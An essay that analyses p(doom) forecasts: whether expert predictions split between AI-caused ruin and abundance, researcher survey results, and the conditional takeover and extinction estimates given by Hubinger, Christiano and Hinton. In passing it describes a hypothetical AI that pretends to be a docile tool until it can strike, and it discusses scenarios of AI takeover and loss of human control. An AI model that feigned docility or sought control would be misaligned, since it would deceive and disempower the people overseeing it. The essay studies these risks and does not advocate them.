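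These arguments have changed MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be on average if humanity survives, compared with the best feasible future. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1%. He later raised it to nearly 10%, and after more analysis settled on 5% to 10%. Because this is an average, we can't tell from it whether his forecast has two peaks.

### The same future in different peaks

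In a comment on the five worlds, the physicist John Preskill asked where a future in which people became cyborgs would belong. Aaronson replied that it could be part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one thought life as a cyborg was heaven, hell or neither. He had written in the post itself that people might disagree about whether a given future was Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

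In November 2026, people in the AI industry disagreed in this way about who should make decisions. Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Other AI leaders spoke of such a future as a loss. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

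Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted this "absurd" in a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also accused rival chief executives of relying on slogans, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

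Anthropic's CEO defended giving AI more independence in particular tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes his examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish, where he thought more independence was clearly desirable in many cases. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs and to limit how far AI can develop more powerful systems on its own. The Straits Times noted that his post didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject. Still, his stated position is clear, and it would be wrong to cite him as regarding government by AI as a good outcome.

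His distinction is hard to maintain because many separate tasks can add up to something like government. If AI drafts a country's laws, plans its budget and advises its voters, people may formally remain in charge while understanding very little of what they approve. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar process that doesn't require anyone to decide that AI should rule.

Disagreements of this kind can change a forecast's p(doom) even if the forecaster's expectations stay the same. Suppose someone gives 10% to extinction, 30% to a peaceful and wealthy world that AI permanently governs, and 60% to an equally wealthy world that people govern. Their p(doom) is 40% if permanent government by AI counts as a catastrophe and 10% if it counts as abundance. The forecast has two peaks in both cases, but it would have three if the AI-governed world were placed in the middle, as it would be by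 someone who thought that wealth made up for about half of the loss of self-government.

### Whether the middle can last

Defenders of a two-peaked forecast can accept much of this and reply that intermediate states are temporary. The world might spend decades in something like Futurama, but, as Bostrom argues, it would eventually enter a state it couldn't leave.

Several descriptions of the middle are compatible with this reply. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that progress will stop at the stage they describe, and they write of what comes next, "We do not know." Aaronson and Barak mention that the AI in Paperclipalypse might pretend to be a docile tool, as in Futurama, until it was ready to strike. In that case, people couldn't tell for a while which of the two worlds they were living in.

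The reply is weaker if the forecast has a date, because a world with only a small chance of leaving the middle each year could stay there for decades. An executive who talks about curing diseases within a decade is making such a forecast, and the world could easily still be in the middle when that decade ends.

Even over a very long time, the world could remain between ruin and plenty. If the yearly chance of leaving this middle range starts at 2% but shrinks by a twentieth each year, because societies learn to manage the technology, there is about a 67% chance that the world never leaves. Defenders of bimodal forecasts therefore need to show that the yearly chance is above zero and won't fall quickly. Competition between companies and countries could keep it high, while effective treaties and stronger institutions could lower it.

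The reply also assumes that a world that leaves the middle goes to one extreme or the other. But if humanity survives and becomes extremely powerful, the value of its future still depends on how people treat digital beings, whether they can trade without threats and who makes the decisions. A forecaster who expects the middle to be temporary therefore needs a separate argument that good futures cluster tightly near the best possible one.

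## What surveys of researchers show

In several surveys between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers divided their probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. In the largest survey, most respondents gave some probability to both extremes, but on average they put about two-thirds of their total probability on the outcomes in between. The averages don't show how many individual forecasts had two peaks.

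### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, the group contacted people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it had 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for taking part. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

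Such a low response rate would distort the results if people who worry about AI were more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average researcher, but those who did were about as worried as the other respondents. These checks can't rule out that worried researchers answered more often than others of the same seniority.

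Respondents had to assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stage called "high-level machine intelligence". They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The table gives the answers of the 2,704 people who did so, alongside the 2022 averages from AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

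| Long-run impact | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 23% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% | 14% |

The top category is broader than abundance, because human flourishing could grow rapidly in a world that still had a lot of poverty and disease.

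Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Altman and Amodei are therefore not unusual in combining hope with fear.

A researcher can be optimistic but worried without thinking middling outcomes are unlikely. For example, a forecast that gave the five categories 10%, 40%, 30%, 15% and 5%, from best to worst, would have one peak, at "on balance good".

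### How many respondents had two peaks

Grace and colleagues plot 800 of the individual answers and observe that many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones. Neither their discussion of these answers nor AI Impacts' summary includes a count of two-peaked forecasts. Anyone could count them, because AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also announced Tom Adamczewski's free software for analysing them. Adamczewski's own report for AI Impacts (2024) is about when AI will reach various milestones.

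The averages don't show how many researchers gave two-peaked forecasts. A group of 100 researchers could produce the 2023 means in several ways. They might all have given exactly the average answer, so that every forecast has a single peak. Each might instead have been certain of one category, with 23 expecting an extremely good outcome, 9 an extremely bad one and 68 something in between. Or 32 of them might have put 72% on extremely good and 28% on extremely bad, almost the same forecast that Amodei gave, while the other 68 put everything in the middle. Only the third case includes any two-peaked forecasts.

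Among the real respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes, so they did not divide so neatly. But some put a lot of weight on the best outcome. Half of the respondents gave it 10% or less, so the other half must have given it at least 36% on average for the mean to reach 23%. Two-peaked forecasts could be common if the people who gave the best outcome a high probability did the same for the worst, but would be rare if they thought the worst outcome very unlikely.

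Counting two-peaked forecasts would require a rule, such as at least 10% on each extreme and no more than 20% on the three middle categories combined. Only 38% of respondents gave 10% or more to extremely bad outcomes, so at most 38% could meet this rule, and the true figure could be far lower. Under any such rule, the count would also depend on where each respondent drew the line between "on balance good" and "extremely good", which was defined only by the example in brackets.

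### How wording changes the answers

Respondents also answered one of three more direct questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean answers were between 14% and 19%, well above the 9% that the same group gave to all extremely bad outcomes. Some of the gap could come from people who think AI might destroy humanity before it can do every task. A likelier explanation is that people shown five categories give some probability to each, while people asked directly about extinction focus on that outcome. If so, either the five-category question makes forecasts look less two-peaked than they are, or the direct questions overstate respondents' fear.

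Asked directly, one group of researchers gave a mean probability of 16.2% and a median of 5% to AI advances causing human extinction or severe disempowerment. A different group gave a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10% to the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. No one contradicted themselves, since each group answered only one of the two questions, but naming a mechanism seems to have made the disaster more believable. Critics had already attacked the survey, notably in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

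Wording affected dates even more. Researchers who were asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away. Others were asked for probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. If researchers' timelines depend this much on how the question is asked, their forecasts of the future's value may be imprecise too, so a small dip or bump in one person's five numbers shouldn't be given much weight.

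### Earlier and later surveys

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts a similar question in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave about a one-in-three chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The corresponding averages in AI Impacts' surveys were 31% in 2022 and 27% in 2023. Expert opinion on whether things will go badly changed little in a decade, but these figures don't separate mild harm from ruin.

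The share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, while the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. Between 2022 and 2023, the average combined probability of the two extremes fell from 38% to 32%. It should have risen if the typical forecast were becoming more sharply two-peaked.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In the year between the last two surveys, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, and their views could easily have changed as quickly again since. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer results in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that those of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human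 extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a betting question about the next survey, and in March 2026 its creator decided to wait for the 2024 results, which were still unpublished.

A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. The 33% could include both people who expect either ruin or plenty, with equal probability, and people who expect a little good and a little harm.

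The UCL team also asked researchers what worried them most. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's Responsible AI UK article on the answers, concludes that existential threats were not the main concern. This doesn't conflict with Grace and colleagues' results, because someone can worry most about a likely harm, such as misinformation, and still give extinction a 5% chance. In their survey, 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and more than 70% thought the same of authoritarian control and worsening inequality. Such harms mostly belong to futures between doom and abundance. Grace and colleagues caution that a scenario could seem concerning because it is likely, would be disastrous, or both.

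*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That suggests more alarm than in 2023, when about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, although the two questions differ. People can favour a slowdown because they expect ruin, expect mass unemployment, or want more time to find out what to expect.

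### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites this as a partial explanation for experts' widely differing estimates, and adds that Field found two polarised camps. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so their worry could explain their exposure rather than result from it. Even if experts fall into two camps, each expert's own forecast may have only one peak.

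Forecasters with strong records disagree with specialists about the risk of human extinction from AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the median answers as 0.38% among "superforecasters" (people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting contests), 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. A 4.75% risk could form a lower peak in the forecast, depending on how the rest of the probability is spread, but a 0.38% risk hardly forms one, and the dispute about the middle then matters much less.

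The institute also runs a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about AI disasters that would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Such a disaster is milder than a catastrophe as defined here, since humanity could recover. Participants considered two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by then.

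| Median expert's probability of such a disaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts expected rapid progress to make the worst outcomes more likely, as people who expect polarisation would predict. But they also expected it to cause more intermediate harm. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Experts also expected losses from cybercrime in 2031 to be about 50% higher than under slow progress. If greater capability had made middling outcomes rare by then, we would expect fewer of these partial failures. However, an authoritarian government in 2040 could still lead to something much better or worse.

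The panel's next set of questions was to cover AI's benefits. Combining both sets of answers could show whether the people who expect the worst disasters also expect the greatest benefits, if the institute compares the same people's answers about the same scenario.

### Whether the numbers are evidence

In September 2026, after Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, two software engineers objected to the use of such figures. Bryan Cantrill argued that it was irresponsible for technologists to spread that kind of fear. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, agreed and gave his objections to the number itself.

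Gold mainly argues that giving a probability suggests evidence that does not exist. Epidemiologists forecasting the COVID-19 pandemic could draw on earlier outbreaks, populations to study and well-tested biological mechanisms. Nobody has observed AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold also objects that Hubinger has less than ten years of professional experience. This argument is weaker, because if no such record exists, another twenty years in computing would not supply one.

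He accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare their beliefs and update them when new information arrives, but he objects to announcing them to a public that will mistake "10%" for an expert measurement. He thinks people should explain how AI could go wrong and leave out the number.

However, a warning without a number still implies a judgement about probability. Gold writes that AI poses serious risks and that it is reasonable to warn people. Anyone who says so must think serious harm is likely enough to deserve attention, but a listener can't tell whether they mean one in ten or one in a thousand. Decisions also imply probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks how high a chance of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. If the answer were 1%, a well-meaning government that allowed development to continue would be acting as if the chance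 were below 1%, even if no official had written down a figure.

This reply is a reason to use numbers, but it doesn't make them accurate. Estimates from superforecasters and existential risk specialists differ by more than a factor of ten, so at least one group is badly wrong. Surveys are much better evidence of what people believe than of what will happen. Whether an executive's warnings and promises express a single coherent forecast depends on what the executive believes, which is harder to check if the executive gives no numbers.

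Gold's objection applies more strongly to a two-peaked forecast than to a single p(doom), because several numbers can make a guess look like the output of a model.

In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, the AI researcher Sebastian Benthall (2026) complains that the warnings rarely specify what would kill people. He suggests a more useful way to be precise, which is to treat risk as the product of the probability of a hazard, the value of whatever is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. For example, if someone puts the chance that an engineered virus is released at 20% and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 5%, the chance of extinction by that route is 1%. Virologists could dispute the 5% without knowing anything about AI. Benthall himself argues that much of the relevant evidence belongs to other fields, and that fear of such a virus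 is also a reason to invest in public health.

### What would test a two-peaked forecast

The future will happen only once, so it can't show whether a 25% chance of ruin was correct, but it can still favour some forecasts over others. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of a bad outcome at about 25%. The first, whose forecast has two peaks, gives 9% to a middling outcome and 67% to a very good one. The second gives them 50% and 25%. If an observer starts out trusting both equally, a middling outcome should lower the observer's confidence in the first from 50% to about 15%, while a very good outcome should raise it to about 73%. However, a very good outcome would favour an optimist who had given it 90% even more. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

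This test works only if the forecasters have named a date. Without one, a world that is neither very good nor very bad might still become one or the other.

Forecasters can also define events too narrowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This major intervention didn't count because the models had already been released. A question about whether AI had brought abundance would be even harder to settle, and forecasters would have to agree in advance which measures of poverty and disease to use.

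People can test some of the reasons for expecting two peaks before any final outcome. One is that AI will improve too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. Some forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. The case for expecting two peaks will weaken if governments and companies respond to early accidents this way and later accidents become rarer or less severe even as AI grows more powerful. It will strengthen if the same failures recur in more capable systems.

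Some of the panel's forecasts can be checked much sooner. In 2025, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI. For 2028, the median expert predicted $35 billion under slow AI progress and $50 billion under rapid progress. The actual figure will help show whether the experts understand one effect of AI, but an expert who predicts cybercrime losses well may still be bad at predicting extinction.

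Ordinary results so far, such as AI's modest effects on employment, are much weaker tests. People sometimes cite them against forecasts of ruin or plenty, but those forecasts are about systems far more capable than the ones employers have been using. Suppose that people who expect ruin or plenty would have given an 80% chance to modest effects by now, and people who expect slow change 95%. Someone who started evenly split between the two views should then lower the probability of the first only from 50% to about 46%.

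The same observation would be much more informative in the panel's rapid scenario. If AI could do almost any job better than the best humans, and several years later most people were still doing the same work for similar pay, that would be strong evidence that institutions can keep the world between doom and abundance. Rapid gains in health and income would be harder to interpret, because they also occur in the race ending of *AI 2027*, shortly before nearly everyone dies.

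## Conditional and unconditional forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave one set of probabilities for slow AI progress and another for rapid progress. These are conditional forecasts, because each applies only if AI develops as the scenario describes. An unconditional forecast averages over everything that might happen. Many of the best-known warnings about AI are conditional, as are many of the promises, so a person can make both strongly while thinking neither outcome is likely soon.

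### From conditional to unconditional

The law of total probability connects the two kinds of forecast. Take a list of situations, exactly one of which will occur. The probability of an outcome is the average of its probabilities in those situations, weighted by how likely each situation is. If the situations are B₁, B₂ and so on up to Bₙ, and the outcome is C, then

P(C) = P(C | B₁)P(B₁) + P(C | B₂)P(B₂) + … + P(C | Bₙ)P(Bₙ)

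where P(C | B₁) means the probability of C if B₁ occurs.

Suppose a forecaster considering the next ten years sees a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence. If that happens, there is a 30% chance that its alignment is inadequate. Inadequate alignment has a 60% chance of leading to catastrophe, and adequate alignment has an 80% chance of leading to abundance. For simplicity, assume that neither catastrophe nor abundance can come about in any other way.

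| What happens within ten years | Calculation | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 0.4 | 40.0% | Neither |
| Inadequate alignment, catastrophe | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 10.8% | Catastrophe |
| Inadequate alignment, no catastrophe | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 7.2% | Neither |
| Adequate alignment, abundance | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 33.6% | Abundance |
| Adequate alignment, no abundance | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 8.4% | Neither |

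The forecaster's overall probabilities are about 11% for catastrophe, 34% for abundance and 56% for neither. The forecaster could still tell an interviewer that superintelligence would probably be a catastrophe without adequate alignment (60%) and would probably bring abundance if aligned (80%). Those two probabilities add up to 140%, but they don't contradict each other because they apply to different situations. An audience that heard both claims might not realize that the forecaster considers it most likely that neither will happen.

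Most of that 56% comes from the chance that nobody builds superintelligence within the forecast period, and much of it may therefore only reflect a delay. If the chance of superintelligence rose to 95% over thirty years and the other numbers stayed the same, the probability of catastrophe would be 17%, of abundance 53% and of neither 30%. However, the other numbers would probably change, because developers would have longer to work on alignment.

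The shape of the forecast also depends on whether it assumes superintelligence. If someone builds superintelligence within the ten years, the probabilities in the example are 18% for catastrophe, 56% for abundance and only 26% for anything else. A speaker who expects either a very good or a very bad outcome may be assuming superintelligence, as Amodei may have been when he split the probabilities 25% to 75%.

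Two people can also arrive at the same p(doom) from very different estimates. A second forecaster might see only a 12% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this decade but a 90% chance of catastrophe if they do, which again comes to about 11%. This person would regard building it as close to suicidal, while the first might reasonably favour going ahead with more work on alignment. MIRI's warning is only a conditional forecast, about what happens if researchers build superintelligence with roughly today's methods. To get an overall probability of extinction from it, a reader would also need to know how likely governments are to stop them.

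### The warnings of September 2026

To compare real statements, a reader needs to know what event each speaker predicts, by what date, and under what condition. The exchange that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a good test case because millions of people read it as a single claim.

*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon wrote, without giving a probability, that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger's figure of over 10% was for "the next decade". Coxon's period ends in about 2030 and Hubinger's in September 2036, so Hubinger's figure does not imply a risk above 10% by 2030.

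The event in Hubinger's forecast is unusually clear because he wrote "kill all humans". The AI newsletter Interconnects credited him for this, although it considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

Hubinger stated no condition, so his figure should already allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence or that someone builds it and aligns it successfully. Maxwell's summary, however, describes a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". That would be a less alarming forecast, because the overall risk would be below 10% if proper safeguards were likely. Hubinger did write that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one, but he offered this as a reason to worry, not as a condition on the number.

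According to TechSpot, Hubinger thought current models posed little risk but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. If all the risk he sees comes from superintelligence, and he gives it a 60% chance of arriving within the decade, then he must put the risk once it arrives above 17%.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit foundation in the same week. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people "could die" as a result. His forecast is explicitly conditional but has no date. He expects the loss of control if the condition is met, but he presented the deaths only as a possible result and gave no probability for them.

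A footnote to the same statement gives Christiano's "all-things-considered" risk of losing control as 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Axios quoted the conditional warning without these figures, which are consistent with it. If "expect" means an 80% chance, and building such a system is the only way people can lose control, then Christiano saw about a 5% chance that someone would build one within a year and a 19% chance within three. He also expected the danger to grow. By his figures, if humanity gets through the first year, the next two carry a combined risk of about 11.5%, or nearly 6% a year.

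### Christiano's later figures

In November, speaking as a private citizen, Christiano said in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that the chance of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he had been impressed by hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. His estimate may therefore have risen since September, but his wording is too loose to show by how much. His September figure of 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% in relative terms, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

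He also said that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. By the law of total probability, the overall risk must lie between the risk at full speed and the risk if developers slow down. For example, if the risk were 20% at full speed and 2% otherwise, an overall risk of 10% would imply a 44% chance that developers go ahead at full speed. He didn't give enough numbers to calculate the chance he assigns to this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as thinking it "pretty likely" that people will need to slow the process somehow, but he was not estimating whether they will.

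A week before the interview appeared, Christiano had opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he compared the chance of a takeover on the fastest possible path to "a coin flip". Reports differ on the period. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) applies the figure to the next year or so, while *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives three years. Three years fits better with his statement to Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. A 50% chance of takeover in that year would require either much faster progress than the current pace or a takeover by something less than superintelligence.

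He told the same audience that there was perhaps a 20% chance that misalignment would stop them living normally within a year, because they were dead, enslaved or affected by "collateral damage". This is twice his figure for takeover, but the two are compatible because the 20% figure covers more kinds of harm.

| Speaker, 2026 | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September | AI kills everyone | To about 2030 | None stated | "Could" |
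| Hubinger, September | AI kills everyone | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Christiano, September | Permanent loss of control | None stated | Superintelligence without more robust alignment | He expects it |
| Christiano, September | Loss of control | One year; three years | None | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | One year | None | Roughly 10% |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | Probably three years | Fastest possible development | About 50% |
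| Christiano, November | End of normal life through misalignment | One year | None stated | About 20% |

### Four dooms in one forecast

A speaker's p(doom) can vary widely depending only on which event it refers to. In April 2023, Christiano told the podcast Bankless that there was perhaps a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level (Fortune, 2023). After people misinterpreted some of the numbers he gave on a podcast, he published a breakdown, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces and turns into diagrams.

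| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future in some other way | 15% |

The 11% is part of the 22%. The two rows about deaths, 11% and 9%, add up to a 20% chance that most humans die. The 22%, 9% and 15% add up to a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future, whether or not many people die. The 15% includes permanent dystopias and unwise commitments that nobody can take back.

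Christiano could therefore have given his p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% without changing any of his beliefs. An interviewer who heard 11% and inferred an 89% chance of a good outcome would have been wrong, since he gave humanity only a 54% chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake.

Most of these estimates covered the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Comparing them with Hubinger's figure requires knowing when Christiano expected such AI. He asked readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and admitted he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

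### Hinton's own view and his adjusted view

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, has given two estimates that differ for another reason. MIRI quotes him as telling an audience in April 2024 that he thought the existential risk was "more than 50%". He said he didn't usually give this figure, because other people thought the risk was lower. His more familiar range of 10% to 20% took account of the opinions of everyone he knew.

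This adjustment works like the law of total probability, except that the uncertainty is about whose reasoning is right. If Hinton estimates 55% from his own arguments and his colleagues estimate 5% from theirs, an adjusted figure of 15% gives his own arguments a weight of 20%. Someone can sincerely hold both numbers, one as the result of their own analysis and the other as the bet they would make knowing that capable people disagree. Anyone who averages Hinton's adjusted figure with his colleagues' estimates counts the colleagues' views twice.

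The event being forecast has also varied. TechSpot quotes him as giving a "10 to 20 percent chance that these things will take over", whereas The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports the same range for human extinction within three decades. Takeover and extinction are not interchangeable, since in Christiano's breakdown a takeover was twice as likely as a takeover that killed most people.

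In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the time he expected before a possible disaster had shrunk from 30–50 years to perhaps ten or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). All else being equal, that should have raised his estimate of the chance of disaster within any fixed period. He still called 10% a reasonable figure and said 1% would be silly, though he said nobody knew how to calculate the chance. A month later he again gave his usual 10% to 20%.

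The range has probably stayed the same because Hinton uses it mainly to show how seriously he takes the danger. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) describes his reply to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said that the figure had no scientific basis. Hinton answered that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. This is a sensible use of a rough number, but small differences between his estimate and other people's therefore matter little.

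### Forecasts that change what they predict

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025 that he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" even though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", as Axios reported. He argued that the higher the risk of doom appears, the harder humanity will work to avert it. On this view, warning of a disaster can make it less likely, because people who believe the warning may act to prevent it.

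Pichai's warning and his optimism are consistent if the warning is a conditional forecast and the optimism an unconditional one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% without a special effort to prevent it, and 5% if governments and companies make a serious one. If there is an 80% chance that they will, the overall risk is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%. The warning would then refer to the 40% risk without that effort, and the optimism to the overall risk of 12%.

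Christiano gave a real example of such a gap in 2023. He estimated a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, but said it would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. He added that "no effort" was hard to define. Companies would fix some dangerous faults anyway to make better products, and it isn't clear whether that counts as effort. Pichai's "underlying risk" is hard to define in the same way.

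A forecast that humanity will rise to the challenge undermines itself if people conclude from it that they can relax, because the forecast depends on their effort.

A forecast is stable if it remains true once everyone believes it. Suppose, for example, that the risk is 40% when nobody is worried, and that each percentage point of risk people believe in leads to enough effort to remove 0.6 points. If everyone believes the risk is 40%, it falls to 16%. If everyone then believes it is 16%, they make less effort and it rises to about 30%. The only stable forecast is 25%, because 40 − 0.6 × 25 = 25.

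In this model, alarm reduces the risk but can't eliminate it, because the effort depends on people remaining alarmed. For the stable risk to be only 1%, each point of perceived risk would have to remove 39 points of actual risk. The model is too pessimistic in ignoring that laws and safety research can outlast the fear that produced them, but too optimistic in assuming that people respond immediately and that the effort works.

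Pichai's argument therefore needs evidence that people will act in time, not only that they should. There is some evidence of this. Maxwell reports that more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government for measures to slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI, and that the House of Representatives was considering the AI Kill Switch Act. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that in October Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. These are signs of alarm, but the letter and the bill won't protect anyone unless somebody acts on them.

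Hinton told *Newsnight* that countries have a common interest in stopping AI from replacing people and would eventually cooperate, but he wasn't sure they would do so soon enough. Christiano gave Patel more specific reasons for doubt. He thought AI companies' risk-assessment methods were probably not good enough to show when things were starting to go wrong. He also feared that if a company slowed down, a rival could steal its work and carry on. Constantin reports Christiano's estimate that fixing the security problem would take months, possibly as many as twelve. With a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, the fix could easily come too late.

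A forecast can also make the danger worse. Coxon said Anthropic keeps racing because it fears other companies would be less responsible. If every company hurries because it expects its rivals to build superintelligence, the prediction becomes partly self-fulfilling.

These effects make warnings hard to judge afterwards. If a warning leads to rules that prevent a catastrophe, critics can cite the safe outcome as proof that the warning was unnecessary. A safe decade would be poor evidence against Pichai's claim that the underlying risk was high, unless critics could show that the precautions made little difference.

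### A test for contradiction

A warning and a promise can be checked for conflict by restating both with the same date and the same condition. If the two outcomes exclude each other and their probabilities add up to more than 100%, the speaker has contradicted themselves.

The forecaster in the ten-year example passes. Without any condition, the 60% warning becomes 11% and the 80% promise becomes 34%. But a forecaster who gave superintelligence, however well aligned, a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe and an 80% chance of ending in abundance would fail, because both numbers would share a condition.

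The same future can contain both abundance and extinction at different times, as the race ending of *AI 2027* does, so a person could give 80% to abundance in 2029 and 40% to extinction by 2035 without contradiction. The test should therefore compare descriptions of the world on a single day, such as 1 January 2036.

Promises often have a condition that listeners miss. Some essays on abundance, for example, assume that humanity has already dealt with the risks. Before combining such a promise with a warning, a listener has to weight it by the chance that humanity will deal with those risks.

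Whether two forecasts are compatible can depend on a single word. "AI could kill everyone by 2036" and "AI could end scarcity by 2036" are compatible, because "could" requires only that each probability be above zero. But someone who agrees with Hubinger that the risk of extinction is over 10% can't also say that AI *will* have ended scarcity by then. Even if "will" means only a 95% probability, the two probabilities add up to more than 105%.

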